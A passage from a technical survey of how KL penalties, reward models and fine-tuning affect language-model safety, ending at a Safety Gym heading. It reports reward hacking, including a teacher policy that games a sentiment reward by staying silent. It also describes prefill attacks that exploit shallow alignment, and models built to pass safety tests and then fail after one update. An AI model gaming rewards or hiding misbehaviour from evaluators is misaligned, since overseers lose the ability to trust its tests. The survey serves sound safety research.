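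The same argument covers any reward whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, with a suitable constant in place of σ. For instance, a reward confined to a range of width w can gain at most w·√(KL/2). With an exponential tail, the maximum gain eventually grows almost in proportion to the divergence. At 10 nats, it is 12.6 standard deviations, compared with 4.5 for a Gaussian. If the tail is heavier than exponential, bounding the divergence does not bound the gain.

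### One rare response with an enormous reward

Suppose the reference model writes a certain response once in a million times, and a new policy writes it once in a thousand. If the new policy is otherwise unchanged, the divergence is

0.001·ln(1000) + 0.999·ln(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.006 nats.

Suppose also that a flaw in the reward model gives this response a proxy reward of 10,000, while other rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mean proxy reward rises by about 10. For a Gaussian reward, the same divergence would allow a gain of 0.11 standard deviations. Including the rare response raises the standard deviation to about 10, so the gain is about one standard deviation, which is still nine times what the square-root law allows. Developers who checked 10,000 samples from the reference model would have only a 1% chance of seeing the response.

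The square-root law's prediction is wrong here, but training doesn't use the law. An exact optimizer would also find the rare response, so the problem is in the reward.

Kwa and colleagues turn this kind of example into the theorem mentioned earlier. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx). They pick a threshold x and raise the total probability of rewards above it to c/x. Those rewards all exceed x, so the mean rises by about c or more. The KL divergence from the reference model is at most about (c/x) times the logarithm of one over the reference model's probability of a reward above x. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than x, so the divergence goes to zero as the threshold rises. The policy's usefulness then approaches that of the reference model, provided usefulness has light tails.

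The paper also proves that if the error in the proxy and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true utility without bound. This result can fail without independence. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the error is Gaussian when utility is ordinary and zero when utility is unusually high or low. The error has light tails and averages zero at every level of utility, yet selecting for an extreme proxy score still brings average utility back to its starting value.

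Kwa and colleagues searched for rare token sequences that scored well on Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The best one they found was so improbable under Llama 2-chat that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by less than 0.03. The theorem requires high-reward responses that add little KL divergence. The search found none, but it covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so better exploits may exist.

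### When the reference model is an imitation

A small divergence from the reference model is reassuring only if the reference model itself is safe. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a reference model that learned to imitate people the designers trust. Suppose those people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1% because the training data can't rule it out. Training minimizes the divergence from the people to the imitator, which is only 0.001 nats here. Any policy that sometimes takes the action has an infinite divergence from the people, but the penalty measures divergence from the imitator. Reinforcement learning could therefore raise the action's probability to 3.7% while diverging from the imitator by 0.1 nats.

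Their main theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives shorter ones more weight. For each explanation of how people behave, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and predicts reward-seeking behavior afterward. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two, so if describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the second explanation keeps at least about a millionth of the first one's weight. A policy that makes the switch therefore adds at most 20 bits, or 14 nats, of KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of its existence. More data helps only as simple events stop being unprecedented, which happens extremely slowly.

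No one can run this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. Mixtral played a student, and a policy fine-tuned from it played a teacher, rewarded when the student's replies sounded positive. With a KL budget of 20 nats per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the sentiment model scored an empty reply as neutral, which guaranteed half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, because Mixtral predicts more silence once the pattern has begun. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and preferred the original model's teacher to the 20-nat policy 89% of the time, and to a 10-nat policy 85% of the time.

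The network's design kept the divergence within the budget, so a badly enforced penalty cannot explain the behavior. The reward favored silence, and silence required little divergence from the reference model. The evidence comes from one small task with only a few training runs, and the behavior was bad but not dangerous.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the data assigns to it. They prove that, with high probability, a KL limit relative to this model is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the trusted people. The model's probabilities can sum to less than one, and the remainder would be the probability that the system asks for human help. There is no practical way to compute such a model yet.

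### Overoptimization measured against a known reward

Measuring the damage from a flawed proxy requires knowing the true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the true reward. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's preferences, then optimized language models against the proxies.

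They used two methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the original model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its divergence is commonly calculated as log n − (n − 1)/n. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

- d·(a − b·d) for best-of-n
- d·(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the other at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000, or 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so they doubt that it holds very near the reference model.

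A first-order calculation explains the rise. When β is large, reweighting by the proxy changes the mean true reward by approximately the covariance between the two rewards divided by β. If the proxy is positively correlated with the true reward on the reference model's responses, true reward must rise at first. The decline comes from the higher-order terms, so we can't predict where it begins from a correlation measured at the reference model. For the decline to occur, the proxy's errors must behave differently on unusual responses, because simple random error wouldn't cause it. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals a Gaussian true reward plus independent Gaussian noise, part of the optimization is wasted on noise but true reward keeps rising.

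Overoptimization also occurs with best-of-n sampling, which has no gradients, importance ratios or step sizes. Errors in a training algorithm's local approximations can't cause it there, so it must come from errors in the proxy reward.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that an explicit KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at any given divergence from the reference model, across several values of β. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have. The penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. The paper notes that this result may be sensitive to its training settings.

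Later experiments produced similar curves with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgments as the true reward. The reinforcement learning formula fit these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for the tendency toward long answers did not remove the decline. In *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), performance rose and then fell for every variant of these methods.

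Aouad and colleagues asked how much divergence a given amount of preference data can support. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy achieved with best-of-n, up to n = 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. The √(log M) curve fit clearly better than the log M curve only for the larger proxies.

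Their theory gives an upper bound on the gain of σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))), where K is the allowed divergence and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Allowing divergence beyond roughly log(pM) therefore does not raise this bound, and 500 times as much data justifies only about 6 more nats of divergence. The theory explains why the gain has a ceiling but not why true reward falls, because its proxy is the best possible estimate given the data. With such a proxy, expected proxy reward equals expected true reward for every policy.

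### Penalties that charge more for rare responses

KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. The chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself, because it sums (π − π_ref)²/π_ref over all responses. For the response whose probability rose from one in a million to one in a thousand, the chi-squared divergence is about 1.0, while the KL divergence is 0.006. For small changes spread over many responses, chi-squared is about twice the KL, so penalties based on the two have the same quadratic approximation at the reference model, up to that factor of two.

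Chi-squared divergence also gives a more robust bound. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain in any reward with finite variance is at most σ·√χ², whatever the shape of its tails. In the example, σ is about 10 and the bound is about 10, which matches the actual gain. Favoring the rare response still raises the reward by more than the penalty, but the penalty is no longer close to zero.

The optimum is also simpler with a penalty of (β/2)·χ². The best policy multiplies each reference probability by 1 + (r − μ)/β, provided none of these factors is negative. For a KL penalty, this formula is only a first-order approximation. Under the χ² penalty, the gain in true reward is exactly the covariance between the proxy and true rewards divided by β, so a positively correlated proxy cannot cause overoptimization while all the factors are nonnegative. This result no longer holds once β is small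 enough to make some factors negative.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) use this idea to modify direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses. DPO compares the logarithms of probability ratios, and their one-line change adds the ratio itself to each logarithm. They prove that the resulting policy can compete with any policy whose typical responses the data covers well. The corresponding guarantees for DPO and for PPO with a KL penalty depend on the worst-covered policy the network could represent, even if training never comes near it. The new guarantee assumes that preferences follow a standard statistical model, in which the difference between two responses' rewards determines how often people prefer one to the other.

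A penalty on action probabilities also doesn't directly limit changes in which states the agent visits. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead penalizes changes in the occupancy measure, which records how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. The paper proves a lower bound on the improvement in true reward when this penalty uses chi-squared divergence. In several environments designed to provoke reward hacking, occupancy penalties led to higher true reward than action penalties in every case. Chi-squared was often better than KL and less sensitive to the choice of coefficient. The theorem does not cover the penalty as implemented, because the method estimates the divergence with an additional neural network.

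### Estimators that pull back too weakly

Computing the KL penalty exactly would require summing over every possible response, so training programs estimate it from samples. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) explains why an estimate such as K3 can have the correct average value but the wrong gradient. The divergence is an average over responses drawn from the policy, so changing the policy changes both the quantity being averaged and how often each response appears. Automatic differentiation of the estimate captures only the first effect.

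The following table applies to samples from the current policy, with w for the reference model's probability of a response divided by the policy's.

| Estimator | Formula | Average value | Average gradient when used as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −log w | Correct | Zero |
| K2 | ½·(log w)² | Accurate only near the reference model | Correct |
| K3 | w − 1 − log w | Correct | Gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the reverse order |

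The error in K3 comes from a linearization. The correct gradient weights each response by −log w, where w is the response's original probability divided by its current probability under the policy. K3 instead uses 1 − w, the tangent line to −log w at w = 1. If a response has become 1,000 times as likely, the correct weight is 6.9, while K3's is 0.999 and never exceeds 1 however likely the response becomes.

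In the earlier sigmoid example, K3 pulls back about half as strongly as it should at θ = −2, the correct optimum for β = 0.5. Training with K3 would therefore continue past that point until the reward and the penalty balance, where the policy takes the dangerous action 51.7% of the time, compared with 11.9% at the intended optimum. The reward and β are the same in both cases, so the approximation causes the difference. Tang and Munos confirm in small numerical problems that training with K3 converges to the optimum for the reversed divergence.

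They point out a second omission in language models. Each token affects which tokens come later, and so how far the rest of the response diverges. A program that computes a separate loss for each token ignores that effect, even when its gradient for each individual token is correct.

*A Comedy of Estimators* provides the most direct test in large models, varying the estimator and whether it is used in the reward or as a loss. Using K1 in the reward gives the correct average gradient. With Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics problems and β = 0.05, K1 in the reward outscored K3 as a loss by a relative 6% on similar problems and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama-3.1-8B, the advantages were 16% and 4%. K3 as a loss, the version common in GRPO, trained stably. K1 as a loss was often unstable, and K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β tested.

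The choice of estimator affected performance in these results, but the reward came from checking answers against known solutions, so they don't show that the choice makes models unsafe. Lowering β improved scores with both stable versions, so it is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from the correct gradient and how much from a different effective penalty strength.

The gradient is simple to correct when samples come from the current policy. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) multiplies K3 by an importance ratio that equals 1 but has a nonzero gradient, which restores the missing term. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, the training library verl has an option that reports K3's value but uses K2's gradient. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) derives corrected losses for both forward and reverse KL, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language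 Models* (2025) reduces the variance of the gradient estimate.

K3 can also fail in the other direction. If the policy makes a response much less likely than the reference model did, w becomes very large. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found that this term amplified instability in language models that generate text by gradual refinement, whereas training with K2 was smooth.

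### Preference losses that see only the data set

DPO and similar methods never sample from the model they train, so they can't estimate its KL divergence in the usual way. For each pair of responses, they calculate ρ, the change in the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the reference model, minus the same change for the rejected response. The loss is f(βρ) for some convex function f. Tang and colleagues prove that the exact minimizer of this loss is also the KL-penalized optimum for a reward model trained with the same f. This result applies to the final optimum, so it doesn't guarantee that the loss limits KL divergence during training.

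Near the reference model, ρ is small and f(βρ) is approximately f(0) + f′(0)·βρ + ½·f″(0)·β²ρ². The linear term favors preferred responses, and the quadratic term penalizes moving away from the reference model. For DPO, f(x) = log(1 + e^(−x)), and this approximation reaches its minimum at x = 2 and rises beyond that. The actual DPO loss keeps falling as x increases, so if one response is always preferred to another in the data, the loss does not limit how far apart their probabilities move. IPO, a related method, uses a squared loss that does rise past its minimum, which holds the policy closer to the reference model.

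The quadratic term also covers only responses in the data set. Suppose the reference model gives probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20% to three responses, and the data compare only the first two. A new policy with probabilities of 4%, 4% and 92% leaves ρ at zero, so the loss does not change, but the KL divergence is 1.2 nats. Tang and colleagues constructed a similar case with Gaussian mixtures, in which training reduced the penalty on the data but not the true KL divergence. The approximation fails in these cases because the data-based penalty matches the intended one only near the reference model.

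### Why the divergence sits in the first few tokens

Even a perfectly implemented KL penalty does not determine where in a response the policy will change. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2025 that the KL divergence between safety-trained models and their base models is concentrated in the first few tokens and then falls almost to zero. An attacker can exploit this by supplying the start of a harmful answer and letting the model continue.

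Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a mathematical explanation. At each point in a response, one can calculate the expected harm of the finished text. The next token receives a gradient from the harm penalty only if different choices would change that expectation. If the opening determines whether a response will be harmful, later tokens receive none. Young calls the point where harm is determined the harm horizon.

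The weak-optimization calculation behind the square-root law also predicts how the divergence is distributed across tokens. The total divergence is approximately the variance of the reward divided by 2β², and that variance is the sum of each token's contribution. If the first token accounts for 90% of the variance in harm, it should therefore account for about 90% of the divergence. Young derives a bound of this form for small departures from the base model.

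Beyond the harm horizon, the result doesn't depend on that approximation. The exact optimum reweights whole responses, and if every continuation of an opening is equally harmful, the reweighting leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, so the policy continues exactly as the reference model would. Better estimators or smaller steps would not change this, because that policy is already optimal for the objective. In real conversations, a model can begin to comply and then stop, so later tokens usually still have some influence on harm, and the predicted gradient is weak rather than zero.

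Young proposes rewarding the model for returning to a refusal after a harmful opening, using training examples that begin partway through such answers. Past the harm horizon, the exact solution adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of recovery. If the base model would recover 1% of the time, adding 4 to the log-odds raises that to 36%. Young presents this as a theoretical basis for training on partly harmful answers, a method that other researchers had already found helpful.

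## Why fine-tuning that starts orthogonal to safety can still damage it

A KL penalty restrains a model only during training that applies it. After safety training, developers and their customers often fine-tune the model again on a narrower task, usually without the penalty. This can make the model more likely to answer harmful requests even when the new data contain nothing harmful, a problem known as safety degradation under benign fine-tuning. In *SafeTune*, a software library for measuring and repairing this damage, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) count more than thirty repair methods.

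Several of these methods rely on the argument that if safety depends on only a few directions in the model's weight space, then updates orthogonal (at right angles) to those directions should leave safety intact.

### Keeping updates away from safety

Near the original model, the loss of safety from a weight change d is approximately ½·dᵀFd, where F is the Fisher matrix computed on safe responses. If nearly all of F's curvature lies along a few sensitive directions, moving in any other direction barely affects safety. A random step would mostly miss the sensitive directions, since if 1,000 out of a billion directions are sensitive, only about a millionth of the step's squared length lies along them. But fine-tuning steps aren't random, so some methods make each update orthogonal to the sensitive directions by subtracting the part that lies along them.

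Many variations on this idea use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Safe LoRA takes the weight difference between an aligned and an unaligned version of the model as its safety subspace. If a LoRA update differs too much from its projection onto that subspace, the method replaces the update with the projection. SaLoRA instead tries to preserve the model's internal activations on safety prompts.

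*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a null-space projection, which treats each protected layer as follows:

1. Run the original model on harmful prompts and record the activations that enter the layer's weight matrix W.
2. Compute the covariance of these activations and find the directions in which they vary most and least.
3. Keep the directions with the least variation and build a matrix Π that projects onto them.
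4. During fine-tuning, replace every weight update ΔW with ΔW·Π.

Suppose a layer receives two activations, and the harmful prompts produce (1, 0) and (2, 0). The method keeps only the second component of an update, so it changes (0.3, 0.4) to (0, 0.4). The first prompt's output would have shifted by 0.3 and now doesn't shift. But the output for a differently worded request that produces (1, 0.5) still shifts by 0.2.

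For the recorded activations, this protection doesn't depend on small steps. If those activations vary only along the discarded directions, and the method protects every trained layer, the outputs for the prompts that produced them stay exactly the same however far the weights move. In practice, the activations also vary a little along the kept directions, and new prompts or later parts of a response can produce activations outside the sample.

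*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) reports that combining a null-space projection with a special initialization left Llama-2-7B-Chat as safe after fine-tuning as it was before. The method also kept harmfulness low when up to 20% of the training data was unsafe. The projection accounted for most of the benefit.

Researchers disagree about whether safety and useful skills occupy separate directions. *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* argues that they do not, based on an empirical study of fine-tuned models. If they share directions, a projection must either block some of the learning or leave some of the safety unprotected. Seth and colleagues therefore treat separability as an assumption that users should test for their own model.

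### How curvature bends the training path

Springer and colleagues argued in February 2026 that orthogonality at the start isn't enough even if safety does occupy a few directions. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

- Low-rank sensitivity: the Fisher matrix for safety has large curvature in only a few directions.
- Initial orthogonality: the first fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in those directions.
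- Curvature coupling: as training begins, the gradient turns toward them.

To see the effect of the third part, treat training as continuous movement downhill for a time t. With g for the initial gradient and H for the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, the weights move by

−t·g + ½t²·Hg + terms of order t³.

The first-order term of the fine-tuning update is orthogonal to the safety-sensitive directions, but the second-order term may not be. That term is proportional to Hg, where g is the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H is its Hessian. If Hg has a component in the sensitive directions, movement along them grows as t², where t is training time. The safety loss is quadratic in that movement, so it grows as t⁴.

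Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, with fine-tuning loss L = −x + c·x·y and safety loss ½λy². Training starts at x = y = 0, where the gradient of L is (−1, 0), so the first step changes only x. Once x is positive, the gradient has a y component of c·x, and gradient descent moves y away from zero. After training time t, to leading order, x = t, y = −ct²/2 and the safety loss is λc²t⁴/8.

With c = λ = 0.1, the fourth-power law gives damage of 0.000125 at t = 1 and 1.25 at t = 10, a 10,000-fold increase for ten times the training. A test at t = 1 would detect almost no damage. The law is itself a local approximation, and the exact damage at t = 10 is 1.47.

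If the first gradient had even a small y component, y would initially grow in proportion to t and the damage to safety in proportion to t², so ten times as much training would do 100 times the damage. Researchers could therefore tell the two mechanisms apart by measuring safety at several points during training.

### Whether the damage is inevitable

Springer and colleagues' proof doesn't establish their claim that degradation under their conditions is "structurally inevitable". Their lower bound on safety loss subtracts an error term of third order in the distance moved, which is proportional to t. At very small t, this error term of order t³ is larger than the damage of order t⁴, so the bound is negative and doesn't show that any safety is lost. At larger t, the expansions may no longer hold, and there is no guarantee of a range in between where they hold and the bound is positive.

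This gap matters because the safe region can bend too. If the safety cost in the example is instead ½λ(y + ½cx²)², the Fisher matrix at the start is the same and all three conditions still hold. The training path still bends, but y stays close to −½cx², so the two terms in the bracket nearly cancel. At t = 1 the cost is about 160,000 times smaller than in the original example, and it initially grows as t⁸.

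In this version, the sensitive direction rotates as x grows. An appendix to the paper allows for this rotation but requires the curvature coupling to exceed a constant that measures the rotation. The main text calls the rotation's effect minor, although it is of the same order as the drift, t².

In June 2026, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, including Springer, stated the conclusion more cautiously. They describe the three conditions as sufficient for degradation and say that static first-order protection "can fail".

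### What Springer and colleagues measured

The experiments applied both LoRA and full fine-tuning to Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, using seven datasets. Another language model graded the responses to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. "Seemingly benign" data contain no openly harmful requests, but researchers chose or wrote them to cause misalignment.

| Fine-tuning data | Type | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, full | LLaMA, LoRA | LLaMA, full |
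|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | Benign | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random instructions | Benign | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | Benign | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 instructions selected by gradient | Seemingly benign | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | Seemingly benign | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
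| Bad medical advice | Seemingly benign | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | Harmful | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Full fine-tuning raised harmfulness every time. LoRA fine-tuning on two of the benign datasets slightly lowered LLaMA's score, from 1.11 to 1.10, although the paper states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

To test the geometry, Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix and found that a few directions accounted for most of the curvature, as the first condition requires. They then computed an overlap score for each fine-tuned model by multiplying the Fisher matrix on both sides by the model's weight change. This score is twice the quadratic estimate of safety loss.

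With full fine-tuning, the overlap score was low for the benign datasets and higher for most of the others. However, it failed to single out the 100 instructions selected by gradient, even though they did considerable damage. With LoRA, the score was not clearly related to harmfulness. One proposed explanation is that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which makes the original Fisher matrix a poorer guide.

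The score uses the total weight change over training, so it can't show whether the weights entered the sensitive directions immediately or drifted there later. It also relies on the fixed Fisher matrix that the theory gives reason to doubt. Its partial success is therefore evidence that the original matrix is still informative after a full round of fine-tuning, which moves the weights well beyond an infinitesimal neighborhood of where they started.

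The experiments didn't measure the curvature coupling or how safety loss grows over time, so the third condition and the fourth-power law remain untested. Springer and colleagues say the curvature calculation takes too much compute. That is true of the whole Hessian, but the third condition requires only the Hessian's product with one vector, which researchers can estimate by comparing the gradients at two nearby points. In the example, the gradient at (0.01, 0) has a y component of 0.01c, so researchers can detect the coupling before any damage occurs.

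### Damage concentrated near the output

In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues measured how the safety geometry changes. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary instructions, starting from both the released models and versions given additional safety training on 256 or 10,000 examples. The additional training had reduced the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answered, to 0%.

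Full fine-tuning on only 100 benign examples reversed this. The rate rose to 85.7% for the Llama model with 256 safety examples and 59.6% for the one with 10,000. The corresponding Qwen models reached 72.4% and 67.5%.

Choosing examples by their initial gradients gave limited protection. One method selected the 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data, but attack success on Llama was still 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. A second method produced rates of 62% to 71%, and for one model the examples it selected did worse than random ones. These results fit the argument that the first gradient can't predict later damage. They don't show that curvature is responsible, because the selected examples may still have had some initial effect on safety.

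Guo and colleagues also measured sharpness, the curvature in the most sensitive direction, as the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for each part of the network. Safety training had reduced safety sharpness about 100-fold in most layers. After benign fine-tuning, it rose 11.2-fold in one component of the final layer, while sharpness for a science question task rose only 1.2-fold. Safety geometry therefore changes considerably during fine-tuning, although sharpness doesn't show whether the sensitive directions rotate.

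The damage could have caused part of the increase in sharpness. The sharpness estimate uses gradients of the log-probability of refusing, which are small when a model is almost certain to refuse. In a sigmoid policy that refuses with probability p, the gradient with respect to the logit is 1 − p, so it rises from 0.02 to 0.6 when p falls from 98% to 40%. This effect doesn't explain why sharpness kept falling in the middle layers.

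The paper interprets the damage as a disruption of routing, in which the model still recognizes harmful requests but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. To test this, Guo and colleagues copied the internal state of the safe model's final layer into the damaged model, which restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusal. This is limited evidence, because the final state almost completely determines the next token. The model's quick recovery is better evidence that the knowledge survives. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and 50 did so after fine-tuning on 5,000.

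The training also lowered the released Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. LoRA did less damage, keeping attack success on the Llama models between 2% and 25% after 100 examples, but the rate reached 31% to 59% after 5,000.

### Whether recomputing the projection is enough

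The drift theorem describes ordinary fine-tuning that happens to start in an orthogonal direction. A method that projects every update behaves differently. In the two-weight example, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss still pushes the weights in the y direction, but removing the y component at each step cancels that push. Since y stays at zero, there is no damage at any t with the original safety cost. Springer and colleagues say that projection methods offer only temporary protection, but they didn't test one.

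A fixed projection can fail when the sensitive directions rotate. With the second safety loss, ½λ(y + ½cx²)², a projection that holds y at zero gives a loss of λc²t⁴/8, or 1.25 at t = 10. Unprojected training would have given a loss of only 0.11, because its path happened to follow the safe region. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) uses a fixed safety subspace computed from the original model.

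Recomputing the sensitive direction largely solves this problem in the example. If training computes it n times, at equal intervals on the way to x = 10, the damage is 1.25/n², so ten computations reduce it to 0.0125. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) also recomputes its protected directions at regular intervals, but it does so to protect general abilities during safety training.

In a large model, even a newly computed projection protects only the behavior represented in the data used to compute it. The projection also has to be applied to the actual weight update, because optimizers such as Adam rescale each weight's gradient separately, and a gradient that was orthogonal before rescaling may not be orthogonal afterward.

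In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested a projection recomputed at every step. They trained Gemma-2b-it on arithmetic problems in which users always proposed correct answers, which taught the model to agree with wrong answers too. To limit this, they added examples of the model correcting false claims about capital cities. Projecting each task gradient to be orthogonal to the gradient on those examples gave the best combination of improved mathematics and reduced agreement with wrong answers. However, each method had only six training runs, and the error bars were wide.

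Safe LoRA did poorly in that test. Azarbal and colleagues suspect that its subspace, the weight difference between the instruction-tuned and base models, captures refusal better than resistance to flattery. In a second test, they trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to keep the misbehavior from spreading to other subjects. A KL penalty computed on about 300 alignment examples was one of the two best methods. Unlike a projection, this penalty doesn't require estimating which directions are sensitive.

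Measuring safety directly is another way to catch drift. After each update, *SPARD* (2026) calculates the loss on a set of safety examples and takes a corrective step if that loss exceeds a threshold. The size of the step comes from a linear approximation, so one correction may be too small. In the example, if the original safety loss has reached four times the threshold, one correction reduces it to 1.56 times the threshold, and later corrections can reduce it further.

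Modeling the starting point in more detail doesn't remove the need for such checks. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Batra, Karuturi and colleagues define an ellipsoid of safe updates, inside which ½·dᵀFd stays below a tolerance. They call the formula exact under a second-order approximation. For the rotating safety cost, the formula predicts no damage from any movement along x, but the true cost at x = 10 is 1.25.

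### Why passing a test says little about the next update

*Hair-Trigger Alignment*, by Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, proves that black-box tests, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs, can't guarantee alignment after an update. Even thorough black-box testing before fine-tuning may therefore miss fragile models.

The proof relies on the same function being definable by different weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. Weights of (1, 1) and (0.01, 100) give identical outputs, so no black-box test can distinguish them. But a small gradient step changes the output in proportion to w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first pair and about 10,000 for the second. The same training example therefore changes the second network's output about 5,000 times as much.

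Bakman and colleagues make a similar change to the last two layers of a full network. They prove that one gradient step on any chosen data, including harmless data, can then make the network produce a forbidden output. They also prove that the number of forbidden responses a network can hide this way grows with its width.

They also trained language models, including Llama-3.2-3B, to pass standard tests of safety, privacy and honesty but fail after an update. After one gradient step on benign instructions, these models answered harmful requests, revealed private data they had supposedly forgotten, and lied. The failures persisted across step sizes and over hundreds of further updates.

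The researchers built these models to fail, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary training produces such fragility. The formal standard is also strict, requiring the model to remain aligned after a single step of any size. Still, the theorem implies that evaluators can't certify from a model's present behavior alone that it will stay aligned after future updates. They would need to inspect the weights, restrict the update or test the model again afterward.

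### Repairing safety with curvature information

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, repair a model after fine-tuning. Their method raises the loss on harmful text, which makes the model less likely to produce it, while trying to limit the increase in loss on useful examples to 0.1. The update is

H⁻¹·∇L_harmful,

where H is the Hessian of the loss on useful examples and ∇L_harmful is the gradient of the loss on harmful ones. Multiplying by H⁻¹ reduces movement where it would hurt the task. If two weights have equal gradients but curvatures of 100 and 1, the update moves the first weight a hundredth as far as the second.

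The derivation starts with a trust region, but the method used in practice omits it, approximates the inverse Hessian, and relies on scaled-down steps for stability. It therefore does not guarantee that the loss on useful examples stays within its margin.

Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three models with LoRA on 15,000 general instructions and tested them on 382 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses.

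| Model version | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LoRA without protection | 25.5 | 24.7 | 21.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 11.0 | Not reported | 0.0 |
| SaLoRA | 8.1 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| Curvature-aware repair | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

The repair also improved mathematics scores on all three models compared with unprotected LoRA. But loss on held-out examples from the fine-tuning task rose from 1.2 to 1.4 for Qwen and from 1.1 to 1.3 for Llama-2. Both increases are about twice the intended margin, although that margin applies to different examples.

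The paper attributes its success to preserved geometry. The original and fine-tuned models' losses correlated at 0.85 to 0.99 across harmful prompts, while correlations on other kinds of data were much lower and sometimes negative. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' evidence that fine-tuning leaves much safety knowledge in place. But the correlations don't show that the sensitive directions stay fixed, because two models' losses can follow a similar pattern across prompts even if their gradients with respect to the weights differ.

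The repaired models remained vulnerable to attackers who supply the opening of a harmful answer. These attacks succeeded 63.0% of the time on the repaired Llama-3.1, compared with 78.4% after unprotected LoRA and 47.4% on the original model. In another test, Bach and colleagues shifted the weights of the Qwen models in random directions, and the repaired version stayed safe over a wider range than the alternatives. This is weak evidence that the model would stay safe through a second round of fine-tuning, because the weights would then move in directions that depend on the new task.

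## Constraint violations measured in simulated robots

Simulated robot tasks are a good place to check whether constrained policy optimization (CPO) and similar methods keep to their limits in practice. Researchers define the safety cost themselves, and the simulator counts it at every step. They can run any policy thousands of times and compare its average cost with the limit they gave the algorithm. For language models, researchers usually estimate safety from a sample of requests and a grader's scores.

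### Safety Gym

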